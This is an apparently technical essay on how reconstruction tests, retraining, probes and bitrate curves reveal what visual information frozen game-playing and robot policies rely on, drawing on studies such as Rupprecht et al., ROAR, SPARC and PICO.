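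Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that imitators often avoid quadratic growth in error if they train with a suitable loss function and use the same policy at every step. In the Atari game Beam Rider, their imitator's shortfall, as a share of the total reward, did not grow as episodes got longer. Errors may grow faster in robots. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), they can grow exponentially with task length when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, even in systems that seem benign.

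The proof of the second bound also connects single decisions to the score exactly. The expected loss from a decision made on a reconstruction is the expected future score after the action the agent would have chosen from the original image, minus the expected future score after the action it did choose. Both expectations assume that the agent plays from the original images afterwards. The sum of these losses over an episode, averaged over many episodes, equals the drop in score. Researchers can approximate it with the agent's own Q-values for the original images, although those are only estimates and they discount later rewards. This weighted form of disagreement counts each switch of action by the expected score it loses, so harmless switches count for roughly zero and fatal ones count in full. It therefore shows where in the game the agent lost its points.

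### Can an agent do better with worse images?

Rupprecht and colleagues describe the original score as an upper bound for an agent that plays from reconstructions. This is plausible because a reconstruction contains nothing about the current game that was not already in the original image. For the best possible agent it is also correct, by a result the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. If someone produces a second signal using only a first signal and perhaps some random numbers, the best decision rule for the second signal cannot earn more on average than the best rule for the first. This is because a player with the first signal could always produce the second one and follow the best rule for that.

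Blackwell's result does not constrain a frozen policy, which is a fixed rule and rarely the best one. Suppose the ball comes high 90 per cent of the time and low 10 per cent. The image contains a cue to the ball's direction that is correct 70 per cent of the time in either case. The agent always follows the cue, so it makes the right move 70 per cent of the time. If a poor generator draws only the more common case, every reconstruction shows the cue for a high ball. The agent then always moves up and is right 90 per cent of the time.

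The best rule gains nothing from this change. Even when the original cue points low, the ball comes high 79 per cent of the time (0.27 out of 0.34), so the best rule is always to move up, which is right 90 per cent of the time with either set of images. The fixed rule gains because the reconstruction removes a cue that the agent relies on too much.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* reports that trained Atari agents that occasionally act at random tend to score higher than those that always take the action they rate best. This noise affects the actions rather than the images, but the result shows that a trained policy can be far enough from optimal for a disturbance to help. Rupprecht and colleagues' Pong agent also had room to improve, since it averaged 14 and other agents reach nearly 21.

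The Atlantis score of 109 on reconstructions, against 108 on the original images, could therefore reflect a real gain. But sampling error is the simpler explanation, because chance alone would produce a one-point gap unless scores varied extremely little between games. Evidence of a real gain would require many more games and a confidence interval for the difference that excludes zero. Researchers should still report recoveries above 1 as they are, since capping them at 1 would hide real gains and bias the average of several tests downwards.

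A recovery of exactly 1 is also harder to interpret because a frozen policy can gain from changed images. The changes may have removed both something useful to the agent and something that misled it, with the two effects cancelling out.

### Usable information

It is tempting to read a recovery of 0.37 as "the VAE kept 37 per cent of the information". Information theory measures information in bits, and in that sense an encrypted screenshot contains as much as the original, since anyone with the key can restore it. A player without the key can do nothing with it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a definition that takes account of who is using the information. They fix a family V of predictors and compare how well its best members predict a quantity Y with and without access to X:

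I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average prediction error, measured as negative log-likelihood, that any predictor in V can achieve without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest any of them can achieve with X. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference between the two is the ordinary mutual information between X and Y. If V contains only predictors that cannot break the encryption, the encrypted screenshot has no usable information about the ball. Processing X can increase usable information, although it can never increase ordinary mutual information. For example, decrypting the screenshot makes its content available to simple predictors.

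The numerator of score recovery has a similar form, since it compares performance with and without the images. Here the family contains only the frozen policy, and the test measures reward instead of prediction error. In that sense, the score on reconstructions measures *usable information*, the information that the agent's policy can extract from the images and act on. A different agent could have a different recovery with the same reconstructions.

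The result is not measured in bits, because the value of a bit depends on the task. Whether the ball will arrive high or low is one bit of information and may decide a rally, while the displayed score takes several bits and doesn't help a player who only has to return the ball. *Which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control?* (2022) gives a more realistic example. A common method for training a model to compress observations keeps the information that helps identify which action the agent took between two observations. A car's actions don't change the traffic lights, so the compressed observation can meet that standard perfectly and still leave out the colour of the light.

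Rakelly tested this with a game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The agent doesn't control the fruit, and codes trained by this method recorded the fruit's position poorly. New agents trained on these codes learned more slowly and scored lower than agents trained on codes that preserved whatever helps to predict the next observation. Because she trained a new agent for each code, her scores measure how useful the code is to an agent that can adapt to it, which a frozen policy can't do.

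Score recovery depends on how the game counts success, as well as on the images and the policy. In Pong, an average score of −8 means winning 38 per cent of the rallies, and an average of 14 means winning 75 per cent. A blind agent wins almost none. Measured by the share of rallies won, the plain VAE's recovery in the same games is therefore about 0.51 instead of 0.37.

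## When a lower score means lost information

The agent may have lost its Pong games because the plain VAE failed to preserve the ball, and won again because the full generator preserved it, but the scores alone are not enough to establish either explanation.

### From a lower score to lost information

The argument for the first claim runs as follows:

1. The agent scored lower on the reconstructions than on the original images, by more than chance would explain.
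2. The weights, the game and the scoring stayed the same, so the difference between the images caused the drop.
3. A difference between images can lower the score only if the changed images lack something the agent relies on.
4. So the reconstructions lost something the agent relies on.

Playing enough games establishes the first premise, and freezing the policy establishes the second. Whether the third is true depends on what counts as "something". If any property of an image counts, including the sharpness of its edges, the premise is true almost by definition, but the conclusion might then mean only that the agent needed sharp edges. Researchers usually want to conclude that the reconstructions lost information about the game, such as the ball's position. If only that kind of information counts, the third premise is false, because a policy can play badly on images that contain all the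 information about the game that it needs.

### Unfamiliar images

Training adjusts a network's weights using only the training images, so its response to other images is largely a by-product. A policy may therefore react badly to an *unfamiliar image*, one unlike its training images, even if the image contains all the information it needs. A VAE's reconstructions can be unfamiliar because of blur, flicker or patterns that the decoder adds.

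Blur spreads an object over its surroundings. Suppose the ball covers two pixels, each 0.6 brighter than the background, and the decoder spreads the same total brightness over twelve pixels, each 0.1 brighter. A program that averages the positions of the brighter pixels would still find the ball, because the smear is centred where the ball was, but a policy that learned to react to small, bright spots might miss it.

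A VAE draws its codes at random, so if it reconstructs each frame separately, an object can flicker, shifting position from one frame to the next. This affects the stack of frames that shows the ball's direction. Suppose the ball moves one pixel to the right per frame, and each reconstruction misplaces it by up to one pixel. Between neighbouring frames, the ball may then appear to move anywhere from one pixel left to three pixels right. Across the whole stack of four frames it still moves between one and five pixels right, so the direction is recoverable, but a policy that learned to compare neighbouring frames can get it wrong. Rupprecht and colleagues do not report how much their reconstructions flickered. Their decoder also enlarges the image with deconvolution layers, which can leave a faint chequered texture that isn't part of any object in the game.

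In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained a standard image-recognition network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. It classified 76.68 per cent of the test photographs correctly. When the researchers replaced a random 90 per cent of each photograph's pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New networks of the same design, trained on photographs damaged in the same way, reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the damaged photographs therefore still contained enough information to identify the object, but the original network could not use it because it had not been trained on such images.

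### Retraining on the changed images

Hooker and colleagues recommend retraining as the way to remove the effect of unfamiliar images. They designed their method, *remove-and-retrain* (ROAR), to compare techniques for producing saliency maps. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on the original images, and use a saliency technique to rank the pixels of every image by importance.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, between 10 and 90 per cent of the image, with the average colour. Do this in both the training images and the test images.
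3. Train a new network from scratch on the changed training images, and measure its accuracy on the changed test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

The more the accuracy drops, the better the technique has picked out informative pixels. As controls, the researchers ranked pixels at random and with an edge filter, neither of which uses the trained network. On three collections of photographs, three widely used saliency techniques did no better than the random ranking. One of them was guided backpropagation, which Rupprecht and colleagues used to weight pixels. Two techniques that combine the maps from many noisy copies of an image did far better than random.

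The equivalent in Pong would be to train a new double DQN from scratch with the plain VAE between the screen and the network. But the new DQN's score would show what a new agent could learn to use, not what the original agent uses. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one that produced the saliency maps.

An artificial example in their paper shows that the two questions can have very different answers. Each data point had 16 features, only four of which carried a signal about the correct answer, and the researchers removed the other twelve first. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until the researchers began removing the informative features. The researchers regard the first result as misleading because the twelve features were uninformative, but the original model did rely on them. The formula for the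 data adds the same random disturbance to all 16 features in different strengths, so a model fitted to such data uses the twelve signal-free features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. The retrained models did not need the twelve because the four informative features are enough to cancel the disturbance.

Retraining thus supports conclusions about the original agent only when new agents fail. If they consistently fail on the changed images, the task probably requires the missing information, so any agent that played well must have relied on it. But suppose a new agent scored 14 on the plain VAE's images. The ball might still be there in a blurred form that only the new agent can use, or it might be gone and the new agent might track the opponent's paddle instead.

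Newly trained networks often perform well with little of the image. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports ROAR results on small photographs where, for three saliency techniques, accuracy did not drop until 70 per cent of the pixels were removed.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 modified datasets, or 2,700 networks in all. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) describes a smaller version with eight saliency techniques, five levels of removal and three repetitions, for a total of 120 training runs. The researchers left out ImageNet because of the number of runs. In reinforcement learning, a new agent may also play differently and reach screens that the generator reconstructs poorly.

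### Controls for a frozen policy

It takes less work to keep the frozen policy and add a control, a distortion of equal size that preserves the suspected feature. In Pong, for example, making every pixel slightly brighter can add as much squared error as erasing the ball. If erasing the ball ruined the agent's play and the extra brightness had no effect, the size of the error could not explain the difference.

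Two distortions that are equal by one measure, such as the area erased, can have very different effects. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, used retrained networks to compare erasing scattered random pixels from photographs of birds with erasing a single random rectangle of the same total area. With half the image erased, accuracy was 71 per cent for scattered pixels and 28 per cent for the rectangle. With 90 per cent erased, it was 62 per cent for scattered pixels and 5 per cent for the rectangle. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a network can use them to fill in scattered gaps, while a large rectangle can hide the whole bird.

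The same effect distorts ROAR. Song and colleagues blurred saliency maps before using them to choose which pixels to remove, and this improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, but it makes the removed pixels cluster together.

A control for a reconstruction should therefore match the distortion in kind as well as in amount. In Pong, researchers could combine two backgrounds with two versions of the ball:

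| | Original ball | Ball erased |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 14 | not tested |
| Plain VAE's background | not tested | about −8 |

If the missing ball explains the whole drop, painting the real ball onto the plain VAE's background should restore a score of 14, and erasing the ball from the original images should lower the score to −8, assuming the VAE left the ball out of nearly every frame. If the unfamiliar background explains the whole drop, painting in the ball should leave the score at −8, and erasing it should leave the score at 14. Intermediate scores would suggest that both contributed.

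This design requires the researcher to suspect beforehand that the ball matters, which a reconstruction test alone does not. A sharp ball on a blurred background is also unlike the images the agent was trained on.

When researchers remove an object from an image, they can make the result more familiar to the agent by filling the gap with something that looks natural. This is easy in Pong, where the ball disappears for a moment after each point, so painting the background colour over the ball produces an image the agent has already encountered. For camera images, a generative network can fill the gap with plausible content.

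An edited image that looks natural can still depict a different situation from the one the agent is in. A Pong screen without a ball depicts the pause before a serve, when the paddle's position hardly matters, so the agent may be responding correctly to that pause rather than to the actual game. A generative network used to fill in the image may also infer the removed content from its surroundings. For example, it might draw a ball level with the opponent's paddle, restoring part of the information the researcher meant to remove.

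### Agents trained on reconstructions

Unfamiliar images are less of a problem if the agent learns from reconstructions from the start. Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022), in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, built such an agent, IRIS, to reduce the amount of real play that learning requires. IRIS practises inside a *world model*, a set of networks that predicts how the game will continue:

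1. An autoencoder turns a frame of 64 by 64 pixels into 16 tokens, each chosen from a learned vocabulary of 512.
2. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, predicts the next frame's tokens, the reward and whether the episode ends.
3. The decoder turns the predicted tokens into an image, from which the policy chooses its next action.

In the real game, IRIS also passes every frame through the autoencoder before the policy receives it, so the policy always gets the same kind of image. The original screen would be unfamiliar to the policy, unlike the reconstruction.

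In Pong, IRIS averaged a score of 14.6 after the equivalent of two hours of play, and the maximum, 21, after a hundred times as much play. Its autoencoder's loss compares the original and rebuilt images, with no term for the agent's outputs. An agent can therefore play perfect Pong from reconstructions that were not fitted to its responses.

Micheli and colleagues also increased the number of tokens per frame in three games where the autoencoder had trouble with detail:

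| Game | Random play | 16 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 227.8 | 420.0 | 570.0 |
| Asterix | 210.0 | 853.6 | 1,890.4 |
| Bank Heist | 14.2 | 53.1 | 282.5 |

When the number of tokens increased from 16 to 64, the agent's margin over the random-play score grew by a factor of 1.8 in Alien, 2.6 in Asterix and 6.9 in Bank Heist. With 16 tokens in Alien, the autoencoder often erased the player, switched colours and put rewards in the wrong places. With 64 tokens it reconstructed the frames properly, yet Alien improved the least. Micheli and colleagues conclude that Alien is hard to learn in any case, so poor images were only part of the reason for the low score.

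The extra tokens also improved the predicted games in which the agent practised, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of image quality during play. And because the researchers trained new agents for the larger number of tokens, the gains show what an agent can learn from better images, as a ROAR result would, rather than how a fixed agent would respond to them.

### From an unchanged score to preserved information

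With the full loss, Rupprecht and colleagues' Pong agent scored 14 on both the reconstructions and the original images. The argument from this result to preserved information has a different weak point:

1. The agent scored about as well on the reconstructions as on the original images, and far better than a blind agent.
2. It could do so only if the reconstructions contained information about the current game.
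3. The only information that would serve is the information the agent relied on in the original images.
4. So the reconstructions preserved what the agent relies on.

The second premise is sound, but the third is not, because the agent can play well with only enough information to choose the right action. The encoder receives the original image, so it could in principle compute the action itself. The decoder could then produce a pattern that triggers this action in the agent's network. The agent would score 14 even if the pictures contained no ball.

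This possibility makes the test partly circular when the generator's training includes the agent's outputs. The loss term Lₐ is low for any image that produces the right Q-values, whether or not it depicts the scene. Identifying an action also takes much less information than identifying a position. By the same calculation as for the ball, identifying one of three paddle movements requires a divergence of about ln 3, or 1.1, compared with 8.2 for the ball's position.

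A pattern of this kind could be too faint to notice. Changing every pixel by 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the weighted error Lₚ. If the change corrected an error of 0.3 in each of the six Q-values, Lₐ would fall by 6 × 0.3² = 0.54. Multiplied by η, this would reduce the total loss by about 0.0005, which is more than the pattern adds, so training would favour the pattern. The images that Rupprecht and colleagues got without a generator suggest that such patterns exist.

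There are also reasons to doubt that this happened on a large scale. The saliency weights heavily penalize a missing ball, and a faint pattern doesn't reduce that penalty, so training still pushed the generator to draw one. The weighted error alone, which has no term for the agent's outputs, already raised the score to 4, so the circularity objection mainly concerns the last 10 points. And if hiding the right action in the pixels were easy, adding Lₐ should have helped in Q\*bert too, but it made little difference there.

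*Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information* (Islam, Tomar et al., 2023) discusses a similar shortcut in a different kind of training, where a network must identify which action an agent took between two observations. If the image displays the last action, as a brake light on a dashboard does, the network can read the action from the display and ignore everything else. The paper's remedy is to use two observations several steps apart and train the network to identify the first action between them, which a display of only the latest action does not reveal.

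### Two checks on the reconstructions

One way to test for a hidden action is to read the ball's position off the reconstruction with a program that has no connection to the agent. In Pong, a few lines of code that look for ball-coloured pixels between the paddles would be enough. In more complex games, researchers can train a *probe*, a small network that predicts the position of an object. A common measure of its accuracy is

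R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true position, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average position. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the probe did no better than always guessing the average.

A probe's failure to extract information from a code is weak evidence that the information is missing. In *Evaluating Learned State Representations for Atari*, Tupper and Neshatian used probes to predict object positions from the codes of several autoencoders, and took the true positions from the console's memory. In Pong, one type of autoencoder still drew the ball fairly clearly with a code of only ten numbers, although the probe's accuracy for the ball had dropped drastically. In Boxing, the reconstructions showed both fighters in the right places, but the probe's R² never rose above about 0.6. The positions must have been in the code, since the decoder could draw them, but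 the probe could not extract them.

For a reconstruction test, the probe should read the rebuilt image instead of the code, because the agent receives the image. Researchers should train the probe only on original images, because one trained on reconstructions could learn to decode a hidden pattern, just as the agent might respond to one. The probe's R² also needs a baseline, because a probe can estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Erasing the ball from the original images and measuring R² again would show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the paddle.

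Even if the ball is clearly visible, the agent might be responding to a pattern elsewhere in the image. A second agent, trained separately on the original images, can help rule this out. A well-drawn ball should be useful to both agents, but a pattern fitted to the first network's weights should affect the second network less. If the second agent recovers as large a share of its original score as the first agent does, a hidden pattern is unlikely to explain the result. The two agents should differ in design or training method, because patterns that mislead one network often mislead similar ones.

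A low score for the second agent would be harder to interpret, since that agent might be more sensitive to blur. Also running both agents on the plain VAE's images would show whether it is. Rupprecht and colleagues had a second type of agent in Seaquest, trained with a method called ACKTR, but they retrained the generator for that agent and did not test the agent on the first agent's reconstructions.

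### What a decoder shows about an agent

Researchers also use reconstructions as evidence about agents without running a policy on the reconstructions. Islam and colleagues trained an encoder, ACRO, to ignore distracting backgrounds when turning images into a *representation*, a list of numbers for a policy to use. They trained a decoder to rebuild the original images from the representation. In images of a simulated running cheetah, the reconstructions kept the animal's pose and removed most of the background. Reconstructions from one of the other encoders they tested kept more of the background.

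The images a decoder reconstructs are reasonable but limited evidence of what the representation contains. The decoder may leave out something the representation contains because the decoder is too weak, and it may add plausible detail that isn't in the representation because it has learned what typical images look like.

The reconstructions do not show what a policy uses. Islam and colleagues trained the encoder without rewards, then froze it and trained a policy on its output, so the decoder's images would be the same whichever policy was trained. In a separate, simple grid-world experiment, the representation captured the position of a block that the agent could move but that did not affect the agent. A policy rewarded for moving the block would have to use that position and one rewarded for reaching a corner could ignore it, but a decoder could draw the block equally well in both cases.

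Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, draws a stronger conclusion from weaker evidence. Pandev trained five kinds of agent in the platform game CoinRun, then trained a separate VAE on the frames each one collected. The VAE trained on the DQN agent's frames produced blurry images, which Pandev interprets as a sign of "underdeveloped or noisy latent encodings" in the agent. But the VAE had no access to the agent's network. The agent affected the VAE only through the frames it collected, so the reconstructions would have been much the same if a human player had collected those frames.

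The blur could instead reflect how varied the frames were, or how well the VAE trained on them. A researcher could compare the agents' own encodings by showing all five networks the same frames and training a decoder of the same design on a hidden layer of each. Every decoder would then rebuild the same images, so consistent differences in blur would come from the layers.

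## How little visual information a policy needs

The reconstruction test in Pong used a single level of compression, so the agent's unchanged score of 14 does not show whether it would have scored the same with half as much detail, or a tenth. Researchers repeat the test at several levels to find out.

### From one comparison to a curve

To measure how little visual information a policy needs, researchers use an image *codec* such as JPEG, which encodes an image as a string of bits and decodes the string into an approximate copy. The codec sits between the camera and the frozen policy, so the policy receives only decoded copies. Researchers run many episodes at a fixed *bitrate*, measured in bits per pixel or per second, and record the success rate, which is the share of episodes in which the agent completes its task. Repeating this at other bitrates gives a curve of success rate against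 bitrate.

A codec saves space by using short codes for likely values and long codes for unlikely ones. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a value with probability p, so a value with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a value with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The length of the whole encoded string measures information in bits. Knowing that Rupprecht and colleagues' code has 100 numbers doesn't tell us how much information it holds, because a single number with enough decimal places can hold any amount of detail.

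If a policy does as well on images compressed to 3,000 bits as on the originals, 3,000 bits are enough for that policy with that decoder. This figure is an upper limit on what the policy needs, since a better codec might use fewer bits.

The curve doesn't show which features the codec kept. In Pong, the ball's position takes about 12 bits (log₂ 3,500) and the displayed score about 9, since each side can have between 0 and 20 points during play. A codec that kept only the score would have nearly the same bitrate as one that kept only the ball, but an agent could hardly play from the score alone.

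### A codec trained on a robot policy's actions

Kim, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Image Compression for Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured such curves for robot arms. A vision-language-action model is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick the honey bottle from the counter and place it in the cabinet", and outputs a short sequence of movements. These models often run on a remote server, so the robot has to send its images over a network. The researchers left the policies untouched and designed a codec, SPARC, to keep what the policies need. It works as follows:

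1. The encoder of an existing general-purpose codec, MS-ILLM, turns each image into a grid of numbers, the *latent*, with 320 entries at each grid position.
2. A small network, the mask selector, decides which entries to send. It works from a short summary of the current image and one of the previous image.
3. The robot sends the summary and the selected entries. The receiver runs the same selector on the same summaries, so the mask itself takes no bits.
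4. The receiver sets the missing entries to zero, decodes the image and passes it to the policy.

Training leaves the encoder and the policy fixed and adjusts the selector and the decoder to minimise

action loss + λ × number of bits.

SPARC replaces pixel error entirely with an action loss, which measures how far the policy's movements, chosen from decoded images, are from those of a human demonstrator. Rupprecht and colleagues' term Lₐ penalised any change in the agent's outputs, but SPARC's loss allows the policy to act differently from before, as long as its movements come closer to the demonstrations.

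Rare visual details take the most bits, so penalising bits directly could make small objects disappear, much as the plain VAE lost the Pong ball. Kim and colleagues therefore raise each entry's bit count to a power α between 0 and 1 before summing, then rescale the total. With α = 0.4, a 32-bit entry counts only four times as much as a one-bit entry. At about 0.053 bits per pixel, success was only slightly higher with α = 0.4 (57.2 per cent) than with the ordinary bit count (55.8 per cent).

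The researchers tested SPARC with three policies on three sets of simulated tasks. The largest set of experiments used 24 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365, such as opening a drawer or turning on a tap. The savings below are averages over the range of success rates that both codecs reach.

| Tasks | Policy | Bits saved compared with MS-ILLM |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa365 | π₀.₅ | 43.2% |
| RoboCasa365 | π₀ | 70.4% |
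| RoboCasa365 | GR00T N1.6 | 24.0% |
| VLABench | π₀.₅ | 17.2% |
| LIBERO | π₀.₅ | 18.7% |

On the kitchen tasks, π₀.₅ succeeded in 14.4 per cent of episodes at 0.015 bits per pixel, 57.2 per cent at 0.053 and 61.3 per cent at 0.080. For a 256 by 256 pixel image, these rates are about 1,000, 3,500 and 5,200 bits, compared with 1.6 million uncompressed. Most of the improvement came between 1,000 and 3,500 bits.

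With uncompressed images, the same policy succeeded in about 41 per cent of episodes. If a blind policy never succeeds, a success rate of 57 per cent gives a score recovery of about 1.4. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers apparently ran 50 episodes for each of the 24 tasks. They suggest that SPARC removes background detail that distracts the policy, which would mean that a frozen policy benefited from worse images. But the decoder has 156 million adjustable weights and learned from the same demonstrations as the policy, with the same loss, so it may have learned part of the task itself. Training the same decoder without a limit on bits would help distinguish between the two explanations.

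SPARC's images scored worse than MS-ILLM's on three standard measures of image quality over a wide range of bitrates, but the policy did better with SPARC's. A researcher choosing between the codecs by looking at the images would probably have picked the one that was worse for the policy.

### Does it matter which entries the codec keeps?

To test the mask, Kim and colleagues kept the trained SPARC decoder and replaced the learned mask with others that kept about the same share of entries. These are their results with about 64 per cent kept:

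| Mask | Bits per pixel | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 0.080 | 61.3% |
| Learned mask without the previous frame | 0.080 | 59.2% |
| "Saliency" | 0.090 | 8.8% |
| Fixed regular pattern | 0.065 | 1.2% |
| Random | 0.064 | 0.8% |

The "Saliency" mask keeps the entries with the largest σ, a scale parameter that the codec uses to estimate how widely each entry's value varies. The mask doesn't depend on the policy or its actions, so the 8.8 per cent is not evidence about saliency maps of a policy. This mask used more bits than the learned one and led to far fewer successes, so a bitrate alone reveals little.

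The comparison exaggerates the value of choosing the right entries. The decoder had trained only with the learned mask, so the random masks introduced at test time gave it unfamiliar patterns of zeros. It may have drawn poor images even when the remaining entries held enough information. Training a separate decoder for each mask would be a fairer test.

Another of their experiments shows how much success depends on the decoder. With MS-ILLM's encoder and decoder both unchanged, the success rate was only 34 per cent at 0.085 bits per pixel. SPARC, which uses the same encoder but retrains the decoder, reached 60 per cent at about 0.08. The bit rates are similar, so much of the difference probably comes from how much of the information the policy could use.

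Fitting the decoder to the policy's outputs also makes the test partly circular, as it did in Pong, but two experiments reduce this concern. In one, the researchers trained SPARC with π₀.₅ and then used it with π₀. At every bitrate, π₀ did better with SPARC's images than with MS-ILLM's, though not as well as with a codec trained for π₀. This makes it less likely that a hidden pattern explains the results, although the two policies are closely related.

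The other experiment used uncompressed images, so the decoder had no influence. The researchers ranked image regions by how many bits SPARC gave them and covered 30 per cent of the image. Covering the regions with the most bits reduced success from 41 to 2 per cent, whereas covering random regions reduced it only to about 35 per cent. SPARC uses many of its bits for the gripper and the target object, and this policy evidently needs to see them. But regions with many bits probably lie close together, so part of the gap could come from the clustering effect that Song and colleagues found.

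### The plateau and the cliff

A curve of success against bitrate usually has a flat part, where extra bits bring almost no extra success. In *Kinematic Hypothesis Context*, Lu (2026) found such a plateau with OpenVLA-OFT, another vision-language-action model, on the LIBERO tasks. The policy received images from two cameras every 0.4 seconds through a video codec that predicts each frame from earlier ones. Uncompressed, the images take about 7,500 kilobits per second. In a pilot experiment, the policy succeeded in 96.0 per cent of episodes on uncompressed images and 88.5 per cent at 9.5 kilobits per second, which is the lowest rate the codec was designed for and about an eight-hundredth of the uncompressed rate.

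This is *saturation*. The policy already gets nearly everything it can use, so most of what the codec adds at higher bitrates doesn't affect the outcome. To find where success collapses, Lu let the codec skip frames, and the policy received the previous frame again each time. When the codec skipped every frame it would normally predict from earlier ones, the bitrate fell to 1.9 kilobits per second and success fell to zero. The policy still received exact readings of the arm's position, so those readings were not enough without up-to-date images.

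Using this zero as the floor, Lu chose three bitrates at which the pilot curve reached score recoveries of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.85. The main experiment ran 1,600 episodes for each codec at each bitrate. The second codec in the table also uses the joint angles and a geometric model of the arm to predict how the picture has changed.

| Kilobits per second | Prediction from earlier frames | Prediction with the arm model |
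|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 22.8% | 43.1% |
| 8.3 | 57.1% | 71.9% |
| 10.7 | 85.2% | 88.5% |

On uncompressed images the policy succeeded in 96.9 per cent of these episodes. Lu calls the steep part of the curve the success cliff and derives how much a better codec helps there. Suppose a new codec reaches the same image quality with a fraction 1 + γ of the old codec's bitrate, so γ = −0.24 for a saving of 24 per cent. If S is the old codec's success rate at bitrate R, the gain in success at equal bitrate is roughly

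gain ≈ −(dS / d ln R) × ln(1 + γ).

The first factor is the slope of the curve. Between 6.9 and 11.7 kilobits per second, success with the first codec rose from 39 to 91 per cent, or about 98 points per unit of ln R. At that slope, a 24 per cent saving in bitrate should add about 27 points. On the plateau between 9.5 and 45 kilobits per second, the slope is at most about 5, and the same saving adds little more than one point. The formula is only a first approximation. At 6 kilobits per second, it predicted 55.2 per cent success for the second codec, but the actual rate was 43.1 per cent because the curve flattens towards the bottom of its steep section.

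Two reconstruction methods can therefore get the same score on the plateau even if one preserves far more visual information than the other. To compare them, a researcher has to reduce the bitrate until the score starts to fall. An unchanged score at one bitrate, like the 14 in Pong, shows only that the score starts to fall at some lower bitrate.

Lu's table also shows that the number of bits a policy needs depends partly on what the decoder already contains, whether that is a model of the arm or general information about what kitchens look like. The receiver can draw the arm in its new position from the joint angles, without any bits from the camera, and use the bits it receives for the rest of the scene. In a further set of episodes, a version of the second codec trained for lower rates reached 72.6 per cent at 6 kilobits per second, with the policy and bitrate unchanged.

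### Imitation and reinforcement learning

The policies in these robot experiments learned mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by trial and error for reward. Their curves show that the method works on a frozen policy, but they are not findings about reinforcement learning agents. An agent that found its own strategy might depend on different visual details, and its performance might drop sharply at a different bitrate.

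Bitrate curves also exist for reinforcement learning, but they may not show how much information a policy trained without compression needs. *Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding* (2025) plots relative performance against bitrate for agents in simulated control tasks, but these agents learned with the compression already in place. As with retraining on damaged images, the results show what an agent can learn to use. *Effective Communication with Dynamic Feature Compression* (2024) compares codecs on CartPole, in which the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. JPEG would have needed an extremely high bitrate for good control, and a codec trained on the CartPole task did best.

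To draw such a curve for Rupprecht and colleagues' Pong agent, one would train several generators, each with a different weight on the divergence term, which limits how much information the code can hold. The score would probably jump near the point where the code can first hold the dozen bits that locate the ball.

### A person in place of the policy

A human player can take the place of the frozen policy. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2021), in *Pragmatic Image Compression for Human-in-the-Loop Decision-Making*, trained a codec, PICO, to make people act as they would have acted on the original image. A training signal can't pass backwards through a person as it does through a network, so the researchers used a detour:

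1. They showed people either an original image or a compressed one, and recorded each person's action.
2. They trained a network, the discriminator, to guess from the action and the original image which version the person had seen.
3. They trained a second discriminator to make the same guess from the compressed image instead of the action.
4. They trained the codec to produce images that this second discriminator takes for originals.

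If people act the same way on both versions, the first discriminator can only guess, however different the two images look.

The researchers then plotted action agreement against bitrate for tasks such as reading handwritten digits and judging photographs of cars. At best, PICO needed two to four times fewer bits than codecs that ignored people's behaviour. Its decoder is a generative model that fills in missing features with random but plausible values, so decoding the same message several times gives several different images. Attributes that stay the same across these images were probably in the message, unless they are so common that the decoder always generates them. Comparing the images therefore provides some of the information about features that a bitrate curve leaves out.

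The features PICO preserved depended on the task. When people judged whether a car was worth less than $20,000, PICO preserved its overall shape and sportiness and varied the paint and background. When they judged whether the paint was dark or light, it preserved the colour and varied the apparent price. Both tasks used photographs from the same collection, so the difference came from the people's decisions.

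In one experiment with a sequence of decisions, twelve people played a car-racing game on 64-by-64-pixel images that PICO had compressed to 85 bits each, half the 170 bits that the generative model's full code required. PICO kept nearby bends and dropped the road far ahead. All twelve players got further along the road than with a codec that sent a random half of the features, and on average they did about as well as with uncompressed images.

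Unlike a frozen policy, though, the players could get used to each codec's images over their 15 episodes with it. One of them described reaching "a mutual understanding" with PICO about when to turn. Some of their success may therefore reflect what people can learn to do with the images. But the codec did not depend on the twelve players' habits, because Reddy and colleagues had trained it on data from a single other player.

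### Policies trained to use few bits

Another line of work limits information during training. Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, put a short code x̃ between a robot's sensors and its actions and trained the policy to minimise

β × expected cost + Σₜ I(xₜ; x̃ₜ).

Here xₜ is the true state of the robot and its surroundings at step t, and the mutual information I measures how much the code reveals about that state. A small β favours policies that use little information, even if they perform slightly worse.

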